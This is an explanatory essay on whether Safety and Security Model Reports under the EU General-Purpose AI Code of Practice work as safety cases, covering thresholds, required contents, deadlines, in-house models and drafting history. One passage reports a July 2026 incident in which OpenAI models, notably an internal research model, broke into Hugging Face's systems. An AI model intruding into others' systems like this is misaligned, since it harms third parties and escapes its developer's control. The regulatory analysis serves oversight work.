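# Model reports under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as safety cases

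## What are model reports and safety cases?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop large, versatile AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. A company that has signed that chapter and wants to release such a model must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must use the report to justify its judgment that the model's risks are acceptable.

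Engineers in other industries have long written similar documents, called safety cases. The operator of a nuclear plant, offshore platform or railway prepares one to argue, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will run (its operating context). The Code does not call a Model Report a safety case. Whether it amounts to one depends partly on the law behind it, starting with which models need a report.

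### Models with systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. Every company that places such a model on the EU market (a "provider") has documentation and copyright duties. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk" also have safety duties.

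Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the chain of products that depend on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this as a standard that rises as the best models improve.

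Legislators added a proxy because there is no direct way to measure whether a model is among the "most advanced". The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The Commission's rough threshold for counting a model as general-purpose at all is 10^23 operations, a hundred times fewer, which is about what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins.

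A provider can contest the presumption, but it must produce the evidence. It may submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but it may not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. On the European Commission's reading, a highly capable model with excellent filters is still a model with systemic risk, and the filters count only afterwards, as part of the mitigation that the law requires. The argument about safeguards, which is central to a safety case in most industries, therefore cannot exempt a model from the regime. The Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

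The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated, but it remains in the text of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A few months earlier, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold as a relic of 2023 and expected tens of models to pass it within months; experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If that forecast is right, many Model Reports will concern models well behind the frontier, and a short justification may be adequate for some of them.

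### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55(1) gives providers of these models four duties. The table lists them alongside the parts of the Code that address them. The wording of the duties follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

| Duty under Article 55(1) | Commitments in the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | 3 (risk analysis, which includes model evaluations) |
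| Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level | 2 to 5 (identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, apply safety mitigations) |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | 9 |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | 6 |

Article 55(1), in the left-hand column, does not set a level above which risk is too high, nor does it mention a document in which the provider argues that its model stays below such a level. On a literal reading, a provider could assess a grave risk, halve it, release the model and claim to have both assessed and mitigated the risk.

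*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, closes that gap. It begins with a Framework, a company-wide document on how the provider assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risks. The Framework is meant to ensure that the risks from the company's models "are acceptable", a word that Article 55(1) does not use. For each model, the Signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) then identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Signatories must complete this process at least once before they place the model on the market, and Commitment 7 requires them to report on it to the AI Office in a Model Report.

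The duty to justify a risk as acceptable comes from the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and Article 55(2) lets providers rely on it until a harmonised European standard is published. Complying with such a standard would give a provider a legal presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers. Following the Code does not create that presumption. Samwald and colleagues write that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could in principle keep every commitment and still be in breach of the Act.

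The European Commission has announced that it will focus its enforcement for Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and that it may treat commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. In practice, a company that has signed will therefore be judged mainly against the Code, and a thin Model Report is a problem under the Code however a court might later interpret Article 55.

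### Who signed, and who did not

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

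The list of signatories has changed. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews when the first names came out, counted about 26 companies, and in April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 besides xAI. By September, eight of those had left, none of them a developer of frontier models, and one company had joined. Not every signatory has to write a Model Report, because providers without a systemic-risk model may also sign. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, so the number of companies that write these reports must be well below 22.

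Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign the Code, while its main American rivals had signed. Meta was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing, though absence from the list is weaker evidence of refusal than a public refusal.

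A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55(1). It has to demonstrate compliance through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means", whose adequacy the Commission assesses. The Commission expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. According to the Commission's page about submissions, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, Signatories send in Frameworks and Model Reports, while non-signatories send an account of how they intend to comply. As a non-signatory, Meta has no duty to write a Model Report as such, but if it follows the Commission's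 suggestion of a gap analysis, it will have to explain what it does in place of one.

### What a safety case is

For example, a railway might want to open a level crossing with automatic barriers to hold back road traffic. The top claim of its safety case is that the crossing is safe enough for public use. The operating context is a country lane with light traffic and a railway line where trains run at no more than 100 km/h.

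Three sub-claims support the top claim: the barriers are fully down before any train arrives, they drop and stay down if the power or a sensor fails, and drivers can see the warning lights in time to stop. Each needs evidence. For the barriers' timing, the railway cites a sensor one kilometre up the track, which a train at 100 km/h passes 36 seconds before it reaches the road, and test records in which the barriers never took more than 25 seconds to close. For failures, it has a log of trials in which engineers cut the power, and for the lights, a survey of sight lines from both sides.

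To turn this into an argument, the railway must also explain why those sub-claims are enough, that is, why a collision could happen only if at least one of them were false. A reviewer can challenge that explanation by asking about a lorry that stalls on the rails, which none of the three sub-claims covers. Safety engineers call this a defeater, meaning a reason that would undermine a claim if it were true. The reviewer can also challenge the evidence, for example by asking whether anybody tested the barriers in frost. The context matters just as much. If the railway raises the speed limit to 160 km/h, the same sensor gives 22.5 seconds of warning, the barriers may need 25, and the case fails even though the crossing has not changed.

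Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, name the same parts objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They put most weight on the argument, which should be about outcomes. The top claim can't be about the product ("the crossing meets the design standard") or the process ("we tested it with the best available methods"), because either claim can be true of a crossing that kills people. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer must use the case to convince them otherwise.

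In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant complying with specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases, which developed in response, give the developer that task. They have since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Buhl and colleagues also cite critics who think safety cases create false confidence because a good one is so hard to write and check.

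By 2024 academics, governments and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind had taken an interest in safety cases for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues sketched what an early one might look like, using a hypothetical developer that offers a chatbot to anyone with a free online account. The developer defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It then makes an "inability argument" that the system is not capable of causing serious harm because it stays below a set of capability red lines. The evidence consists of test results, reports by outside attackers, consultations with experts on where to set the red lines, and forecasts of how much better prompting and tools might improve the model's capabilities after release. The safety case includes a buffer for a year of such improvements, and the developer must write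 a new case once they exceed it.

The paper offers this sketch only to illustrate the form and does not claim that it is sound. That caution seems right, because it is hard to see how capability tests could support a figure like one in ten million. But the sketch shows that the form can fit a general-purpose model that millions of people use for any purpose. The Code's drafters also knew of the sketch, since Markus Anderljung, one of the paper's five authors, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the safety chapter.

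### A safety case by another name?

A Signatory has to justify the claim that its model's risks are acceptable. This is a claim about an outcome, and under the definition above, a document that properly argues for such a claim from evidence is a safety case, even if it isn't labelled as one. The missing label also matters little because Signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. However, calling Model Reports "de facto" safety cases could mean quite different things, and evidence that they are safety cases in one sense may not show that they are in another.

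Someone who calls a model report a safety case might mean that the two documents have the same content. Readers can test this by checking first the Code, then any reports that become public, to see whether a model report defines acceptable risk, gives evidence, states the conditions under which its conclusion holds, and explains how the evidence supports that conclusion. The explanation is the part most likely to be missing. For example, a report might present a hundred pages of test results and then say "we therefore consider the risk acceptable" without explaining why the results support that conclusion.

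Or the person might mean that the report has the same function in the provider's decision. Developers typically write a safety case before deciding whether to build, buy or release something, and use it to inform that decision. The Code's process fits this use, since it puts the full assessment before release and sends the provider back to the start if the model does not pass. But a company could follow that process, decide to release a model based on internal discussions, and have its staff write up the justification afterwards. Such a report might be faultless in content and have played no part in the decision. The best evidence that a report did play a part would be a release that the company postponed or changed because the argument in the draft did not hold up.

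The last possibility is that the report receives the same scrutiny from a regulator as a safety case would. A safety case has a reviewer, and Buhl and colleagues note that in some settings the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that such access is enough, arguing that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions.

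If that is correct, it weakens both the claim about content and the claim about scrutiny. The railway's safety case would state choices of this kind as premises, and a reviewer cannot contest a premise that isn't written down. But the complaint overstates at least one point about the Code. Signatories must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in the Framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so they do have to defend what they mean by "safe". Whether they must also defend the decision to stop testing depends on what the report must contain.

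## What must a model report contain, and when is it due?

A Signatory must disclose much of what a reviewer would need to question its decision to stop testing, such as the test results and the time the testers had, but no item in the Model Report requires it to defend that decision. In the European Commission's final text, Measures 7.1 to 7.5 cover the contents of the report, while 7.6 and 7.7 cover updates and delivery. The Code has no template. A Signatory may refer to documents that the AI Office already holds, and it may write one report for several models if the risk assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

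### The justification

Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", comes closest to a safety case. The company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and give details of its safety margins (the allowances made for error and change). It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model.

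Heron is an invented model, and its developer is assessing the risk that it helps somebody make a biological weapon. In the developer's tests, Heron completes 35% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks. Under the developer's Framework, the risk becomes unacceptable at 60%. The developer estimates that better prompting and tools might add 15 percentage points after release, so it adds those points as a safety margin, assumes a score of 50%, and concludes that Heron is still below the limit.

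To justify that conclusion, the developer must explain why these tasks are a good measure of the danger and why 15 points are enough. (The Framework covers the 60% limit itself.) The developer needs a similar argument for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the three other risks that every Signatory must consider: humans losing control of the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also cover any further systemic risks it has identified, and the overall risk.

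The amount of explanation the AI Office can insist on depends partly on the word "detailed", which the Code's glossary does not define. The Code does distinguish it from a "high-level description", which is enough for the model's architecture and the company's plans for the next six months. A company that gives only a high-level justification where the Code requires a detailed one has therefore given less than it agreed to.

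The conditions under which the justification fails resemble the operating context in a safety case, such as the speed limit at the level crossing. For Heron, they might include a prompting method that adds more than 15 points, or a connection to specialist biology software. If a listed condition occurs, the company has grounds to update the report. The company would gain little by keeping the list short or vague to avoid updates, because a material change in the model's capabilities, tools or use can require an update whether or not it was listed. A specific list mainly helps the reviewer, by showing which assumptions the company thinks could fail.

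The account of the decision must cover whether outsiders such as governments had any input, and whether and how independent evaluators did. This account is the report's best evidence on whether the justification influenced the decision, though it is limited. Measure 7.2 does not expressly require the company to state who decided, what the alternatives were or whether anybody objected, although it would be hard to describe a decision properly without these details. A company that decided first and wrote the justification afterwards would still comply, as long as it described this truthfully and delivered the report on time.

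### The model and its intended behaviour

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe the model's architecture, training method and data, capabilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. The company must also list the versions it offers or uses, with any differences in their risks and safeguards, and explain how it has used the model and expects people to use it.

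The report must also contain a model specification describing how the company intends the model to behave. It covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

The Code does not state how detailed a model specification must be. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) derives the level of detail from the requirement's purpose, which Chan takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether the safeguards suit the risks. On that reading, a company must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons is too vague if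 it leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. OpenAI's public specification has more than 30 principles, so hundreds of pairs could conflict, but Chan would require a company to rank two principles only where their conflict matters for systemic risk, such as when honesty would mean revealing dangerous information.

The Code's reference to "the system prompt" is also ambiguous, since one model can run with several. Chan argues that the report must include the prompts for all the company's own products that use the model. In its chat product, xAI instructed Grok 4 to take a non-partisan view on certain political questions, but it left this instruction out of the version for software developers. If the AI Office saw only the chat prompt, it would overestimate the developer version's protection against manipulation.

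Chan's reading is not binding, but it fits the Code's rule that Signatories interpret every Measure in light of its purpose. It also helps the AI Office spot omissions. For example, if a company advertises that a model can work alone for hours but its specification doesn't describe the limits of that autonomy, the AI Office can ask why.

### The evidence

Measure 7.3 is the longest of the seven and requires most of the evidence. The company must describe how it identified the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how it thinks each risk could lead to harm. It must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts either numerical estimates or labels such as "moderate", though labels are much less useful to a reviewer.

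The company must report all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, it must describe the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with human performance. It must also explain its "elicitation", the technical work of getting the model to perform as well as it can, because a model can score below its ability if the testers give it poor instructions or too little time to reason.

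The report must also compare the risks with the safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. This comparison shows how far the justification depends on the safeguards. If Heron's risk is low in both cases, a flaw in its filters matters little. If the risk is high without the filters and low with them, the case for releasing Heron depends mostly on the filters, and the AI Office should look hardest at how the developer tested them. An appendix to the Code likewise requires companies to test their safeguards more broadly and deeply the more the decision depends on them.

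For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let the AI Office check whether the company has interpreted the score correctly. Five samples will usually reveal an error that affects most runs but often miss one that affects few. Suppose a software fault cut Heron off early in 10% of the test runs, making it look less capable than it is. The chance that five random samples contain none of those runs is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With 30 samples, it falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any test on which the justification depends.

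The company must also describe the access and resources that its evaluation teams received. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so the AI Office would have reason to question a report that testers had only four. Measure 10.1 also requires Signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. The decision to stop testing is surely one of these. This partly answers Martino Lena's complaint that nothing compels companies to disclose that such choices were decisions, but the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

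The report must describe every safety mitigation, explain why it is robust enough, for instance against users who try to get round it, and state its limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect. A company that states these limitations honestly will write down some of the defeaters to its own claim. For security, the company must likewise name the kinds of attacker it wants to keep out and explain how its defences do so. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

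Two companies could supply all this information in quite different forms. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that biological evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that companies have mostly evaluated the standard public release and less consistently considered other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access. A reviewer may therefore understand the argument for one model without knowing whether that model is riskier than a competitor's.

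### Outside evaluators and news about the field

Most of this evidence comes from the company that wants to release the model. Measure 7.4 also requires the company to attach any available reports from the independent external evaluators who tested the model and from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The company must explain why it chose those evaluators. Evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and attaching a report does not imply that the company agrees with it.

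If no outsider tested the model, the company must show that one of two exceptions applied. One is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has already been through the process. The other is that the company searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must take the additional uncertainty into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, which should make it harder to justify accepting the risk.

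Measure 7.5, which has no real counterpart in the railway's safety case, requires the company to tell the AI Office about anything in its work that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a new way to improve capabilities or a sign that models' written reasoning is becoming harder for humans to follow. Such a discovery could undermine other companies' justifications, and those companies may not know about it. The AI Office can pass on relevant information, and Signatories must consider what it sends them when they identify risks. But confidentiality rules limit what it can share, and companies may most want to protect the most useful discoveries.

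### The timetable

A Signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may not redact anything unless national security law requires it to. The AI Office may grant a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the Signatory is acting in good faith and the Signatory immediately supplies an interim report with the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The delay applies only to delivering the report, not to the risk assessment. During the delay, the public may be using the model while the AI Office has the justification but little of the evidence behind it.

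After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include the conditions it listed itself, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old results. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved another company's similar model. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for such updates. If the company changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market.

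Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Each update includes a version number and a log of what changed and why.

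The table shows how these rules apply to Heron if its developer has just signed the Code and has never had a model with systemic risk before.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer works out that Heron's training will exceed 10^25 operations |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission; the developer does so |
| 22 February | Last day to approve the Framework, four weeks after notification; the AI Office must have access within five business days, by 1 March |
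| 5 to 30 April | Outside evaluators test Heron for 20 business days |
| 1 June | The developer releases Heron in the EU and gives the AI Office a full or interim Model Report |
| 22 June | Last day for the full report, if the developer sent an interim one |
| 13 September | The developer approves an updated report that covers a new link between Heron and biology software |
| 15 September | The developer launches the link |
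| 20 September | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report |
| 20 March 2028 | Next six-monthly update, counted from 20 September |

The developer easily meets the Framework's second deadline, which is two weeks before release. It has five business days from internal approval to share the September update, so the AI Office may receive it three business days after customers get the new feature. The developer need not make the March update if it is about to release a stronger model, say on 10 April.

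The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. It also gave Signatories a year in which the AI Office would treat incomplete implementation as good faith. That year ended on 2 August 2026, so Heron's developer could not rely on it.

### Models used only in-house

All these dates depend on the day a company places a model on the EU market. A company does this when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include cloud services, chatbots, mobile apps and copies on a customer's own infrastructure. A model that a company is still training or testing is not on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available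 internally for six months before its public release.

Some of the Code's duties apply before a model is released. Signatories agree to run lighter evaluations during development, and to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But they do not have to justify that judgment in a Model Report until release. The report must then describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Signatories that never release a model may never have to write a report on it.

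Lawyers disagree about how far the Act exempts models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that guide the interpretation of the Act, exempts a model that its provider uses only in its own internal processes, as long as this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that models used only internally are generally out of scope, subject to those two conditions. The European Commission instead counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for a product or service or affects the rights of people in the Union.

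Since both apply the same conditions, much depends on the meaning of "essential". A company might keep its strongest model in-house and use it to write most of the code for the chatbot it sells. The AI Office could argue that the chatbot would not exist in its present form without that model. The company could reply that its engineers used to write such code themselves and could do so again.

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, argues more broadly that in-house use can itself place a model on the market. The Act applies to an AI system, meaning a model together with the software around it, once a provider "puts it into service", which includes supplying the system for the provider's own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. A model that does serious work inside a company usually runs in a system of this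 kind because it needs access to code, tools and computing power. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would, strangely, cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

The same recital weakens the argument, since its exemption for purely internal processes applies "in any case". The words "in the Union" are another obstacle if the staff who use the model all work in California. Pistillo examines other provisions that could cover such systems, including one for systems whose output people use in the Union. Models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are also exempt. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, so that a general-purpose model with several uses would not qualify, but accepts that the overall question remains open. Legislators could have avoided the uncertainty by addressing internal use expressly,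 as California's Senate Bill 53 does in requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from this case and argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts their in-house models. If Pistillo's broader reading is right, a Signatory would have to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time its staff started using such a model in the Union, and the report's justification would have to address the risk of a break-in before one happened.

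### Smaller firms and the public version

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may include less detail in their reports, as far as their size and capacity require. They must still justify why the risk is acceptable. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

This relief may matter more than the drafters expected. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the threshold doesn't change, more of the reports will come from firms that cannot afford a large evaluation team.

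The public will see less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, a Signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it need not publish one if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations at a high level. It need not include the justification from Measure 7.2 or the conditions under which that justification would fail, so a company could send the AI Office a complete safety case and publish a summary that leaves out the argument.

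## Why does the Code speak of reports and not of safety cases?

The Model Report has been a "report" since the first published draft of the Code. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, that draft had two central documents, and the one on individual models was called the Safety and Security Report. The drafts give no sign that the drafters began with the term "safety case" and later softened it. The phrase does not occur in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) or in their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final Code does not call the Model Report a safety case either. The versions do differ in how a company had to justify its decisions in the report.

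The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) is dated 14 November 2024. The second draft followed on 19 December, the third on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July. The drafters were independent experts appointed by the AI Office to chair and vice-chair four working groups. The same nine experts led the safety part of the second draft, the third draft and the final text, so a change of authors cannot explain the changes in wording between these versions.

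The chairs received 427 submissions in a consultation before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants to rate the text measure by measure and gave them two weeks to respond. In the next two drafts, the chairs included boxes explaining their main changes. These boxes are the best evidence of why the text changed, but they summarise objections without naming or counting the objectors.

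| Version | Name of the document | Key wording on the justification |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | Safety and Security Report (Measure 13) | The report must match what the company used internally for its decision (13.8) |
| 19 December 2024 | Safety and Security Model Report (Commitment 5) | "A clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the safety and security claims behind a deployment decision (5.3) |
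| 11 March 2025 | Safety and Security Model Report (Commitment II.8) | "A clear chain of reasoning" that gives "sufficient justification" that the systemic risk is acceptable (II.8.2) |
| 10 July 2025 | Safety and Security Model Report (Commitment 7) | A "detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable (7.2) |

The chairs said they added the word "Model" in the second draft to emphasise that each report concerns a particular model, while keeping a clear connection to the company-wide Framework. Their box on the report mentions no earlier safety-case requirement, but it does discuss the removal of Measure 13.8, which affected the report more than the new name did.

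### The report and the actual decision

Measure 13.8 of the first draft required the report to match what the company used internally for a particular development or deployment decision. This would have ruled out a report that justified the decision on different grounds. For example, managers at Heron's developer might approve Heron's release because they trust the filters that block dangerous questions, while the staff who write the report base the case on Heron's test score of 35%, which stays below the limit of 60% even with the safety margin. Every sentence in the report could be true, but the AI Office would spend its time checking the tests when the decision had depended on the filters.

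According to the second draft, some respondents objected that the requirement was onerous and would harm companies' internal decision-making. The chairs suggested, for example, that legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. Lawyers would have a reason to do so if an alarming internal memo could end up in a report to the regulator. The company might then learn less about its own model, which would defeat the purpose of the report.

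This worry is reasonable, but the chairs presented it as a possibility and cited no case in which it had happened. It also applies more to early research than to the final document managers use to make their decision. A narrower rule could have covered only that document and left researchers' notes alone. The second draft does not discuss such a compromise or record whether anybody defended Measure 13.8. It also does not identify the objectors as providers, although providers had the most obvious interest in the change.

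The chairs replaced the requirement with Measure 5.3, which called for the reasoning and information "used to justify" a deployment decision. This links the reported reasoning to the decision more weakly, because the reasoning a company uses to justify a decision to a regulator may differ from the reasoning that led to it.

A second link to the decision survived for another three months. Under Measure 6.3 of the second draft, a Signatory had to make sure, before deploying a model internally or externally, that it had fully documented its evidence as part of a Model Report. This would have put much of the report's content in place before the company's own staff began to use the model. (It is unclear how far the rule reached, because the same draft required Model Reports only for models placed on the EU market.)

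The third draft left the rule out. The chairs said they had shortened this part to remove overlap with other commitments. The rule did overlap for public releases, since the report was due by the release date anyway. For internal use, the closest remaining provision was a duty to "consider notifying" the AI Office when a company put a very capable model into significant internal use without planning to sell it in the EU.

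The final Code partly restores the link by requiring the company to describe how it decided to proceed. If Heron's managers relied on the filters, an honest description would reveal that. But the justification itself may still rest on different grounds from the decision, which Measure 13.8 would have prevented.

### From a "chain of reasoning" to a "detailed justification"

Of the later versions, the second draft comes closest to the language of safety cases. Its Measure 5.3 required evidence, "safety and security claim(s)", a clear chain of reasoning between them, and the conditions under which the conclusions would no longer hold. These are the four parts of the safety case in the level-crossing example, under slightly different names. The draft gave the example of a company showing how its mitigations bring a model's risk below the unacceptable tier.

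In one respect, though, Measure 5.3 required something other than a safety case. The company had to justify a deployment decision, and the draft encouraged it to also consider the benefits of releasing the model. A safety case argues only that a system is safe enough, and someone else decides whether releasing it is a good idea.

The third draft kept the phrase "a clear chain of reasoning", but the company now had to use that reasoning to show that the model's systemic risk was acceptable, with a sufficient safety margin, and to explain the margin. The chairs said they had narrowed the clause because of feedback about the many factors that can influence a deployment decision. A competitor's planned release date might be one such factor, and the AI Office has little need for a company's reasoning about it. The narrower clause is easier to comply with and closer to a safety case, because it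 requires a single claim about risk.

Measure II.8.3 of the third draft required companies to justify "all decisions" they made while estimating systemic risk, in particular their choice between numerical and descriptive estimates. These decisions would probably have included the decision to stop testing. The final Code does not require these justifications in the report, so Martino Lena's complaint about undisclosed choices would have been weaker against the third draft.

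Between March and July 2025, the Code's wording changed from a "clear chain of reasoning" to a "detailed justification". The clause kept most of its content, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the argument would fail, but it no longer expressly required the reasoning to start from the information and data in the report.

The difference between the third draft and the final text matters when a justification is bad. Suppose Heron's developer writes ten pages about the qualifications of its expert panel, how often the panel met and how carefully it reviewed the test results, and then states that the panel found the risk acceptable. This is detailed, but it does not explain why a score of 35% on laboratory troubleshooting means that Heron would be of little help to somebody building a weapon. Under the third draft, the AI Office could have quoted the clause and asked for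 the missing explanation. Under the final text, it has to argue that ten pages without that explanation do not justify anything. It would have a good argument, but the company would have more room to disagree.

The boxes in the drafts were written before this last change, so they cannot explain it. They do show that the phrase was kept after one round of comments, and neither draft reports an objection to it. The chairs may have been editing for clarity, since they wrote in the third draft that the text was not yet as clear as they expected the final version to be. They may also have meant to ask for less, and the drafts do not show which explanation is right.

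The final Code is stricter than the third draft in other places, so the change was not part of a general retreat. It requires random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which the third draft did not. The second draft required companies to reassess their models at least every six months, and the third draft replaced this with updates after material changes, to avoid unnecessary work. The final Code requires both regular updates and updates after material changes for a company's most capable models, with exceptions.

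### The numerical targets

The second draft also proposed numerical targets, which it called key performance indicators, and many of them concerned the evidence in the Model Report. The chairs described them as preliminary and asked for comments. The third draft contained none, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final Code. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The table compares some of the targets with the third draft's reporting duties on the same subjects.

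| Proposed indicator | Target | Reporting duty in the third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% | Explain why each evaluation is state of the art |
| Share of evaluations with high internal and external validity (accurate in the test setting and informative about behaviour outside it) | 75% | Explain the validity of each evaluation |
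| Share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that somebody has reproduced | 50% | Explain the reproducibility of each evaluation |
| Share of evaluations that state their uncertainty | 100% | Explain the uncertainty in the results |
| Share of risks that the report compares with and without mitigations | 100% | Make the comparison "as appropriate" |
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation for the highest risk tiers, relative to the company's largest non-safety project | 75% | Explain the elicitation work for each evaluation |

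The duties in the first three rows applied only to larger companies.

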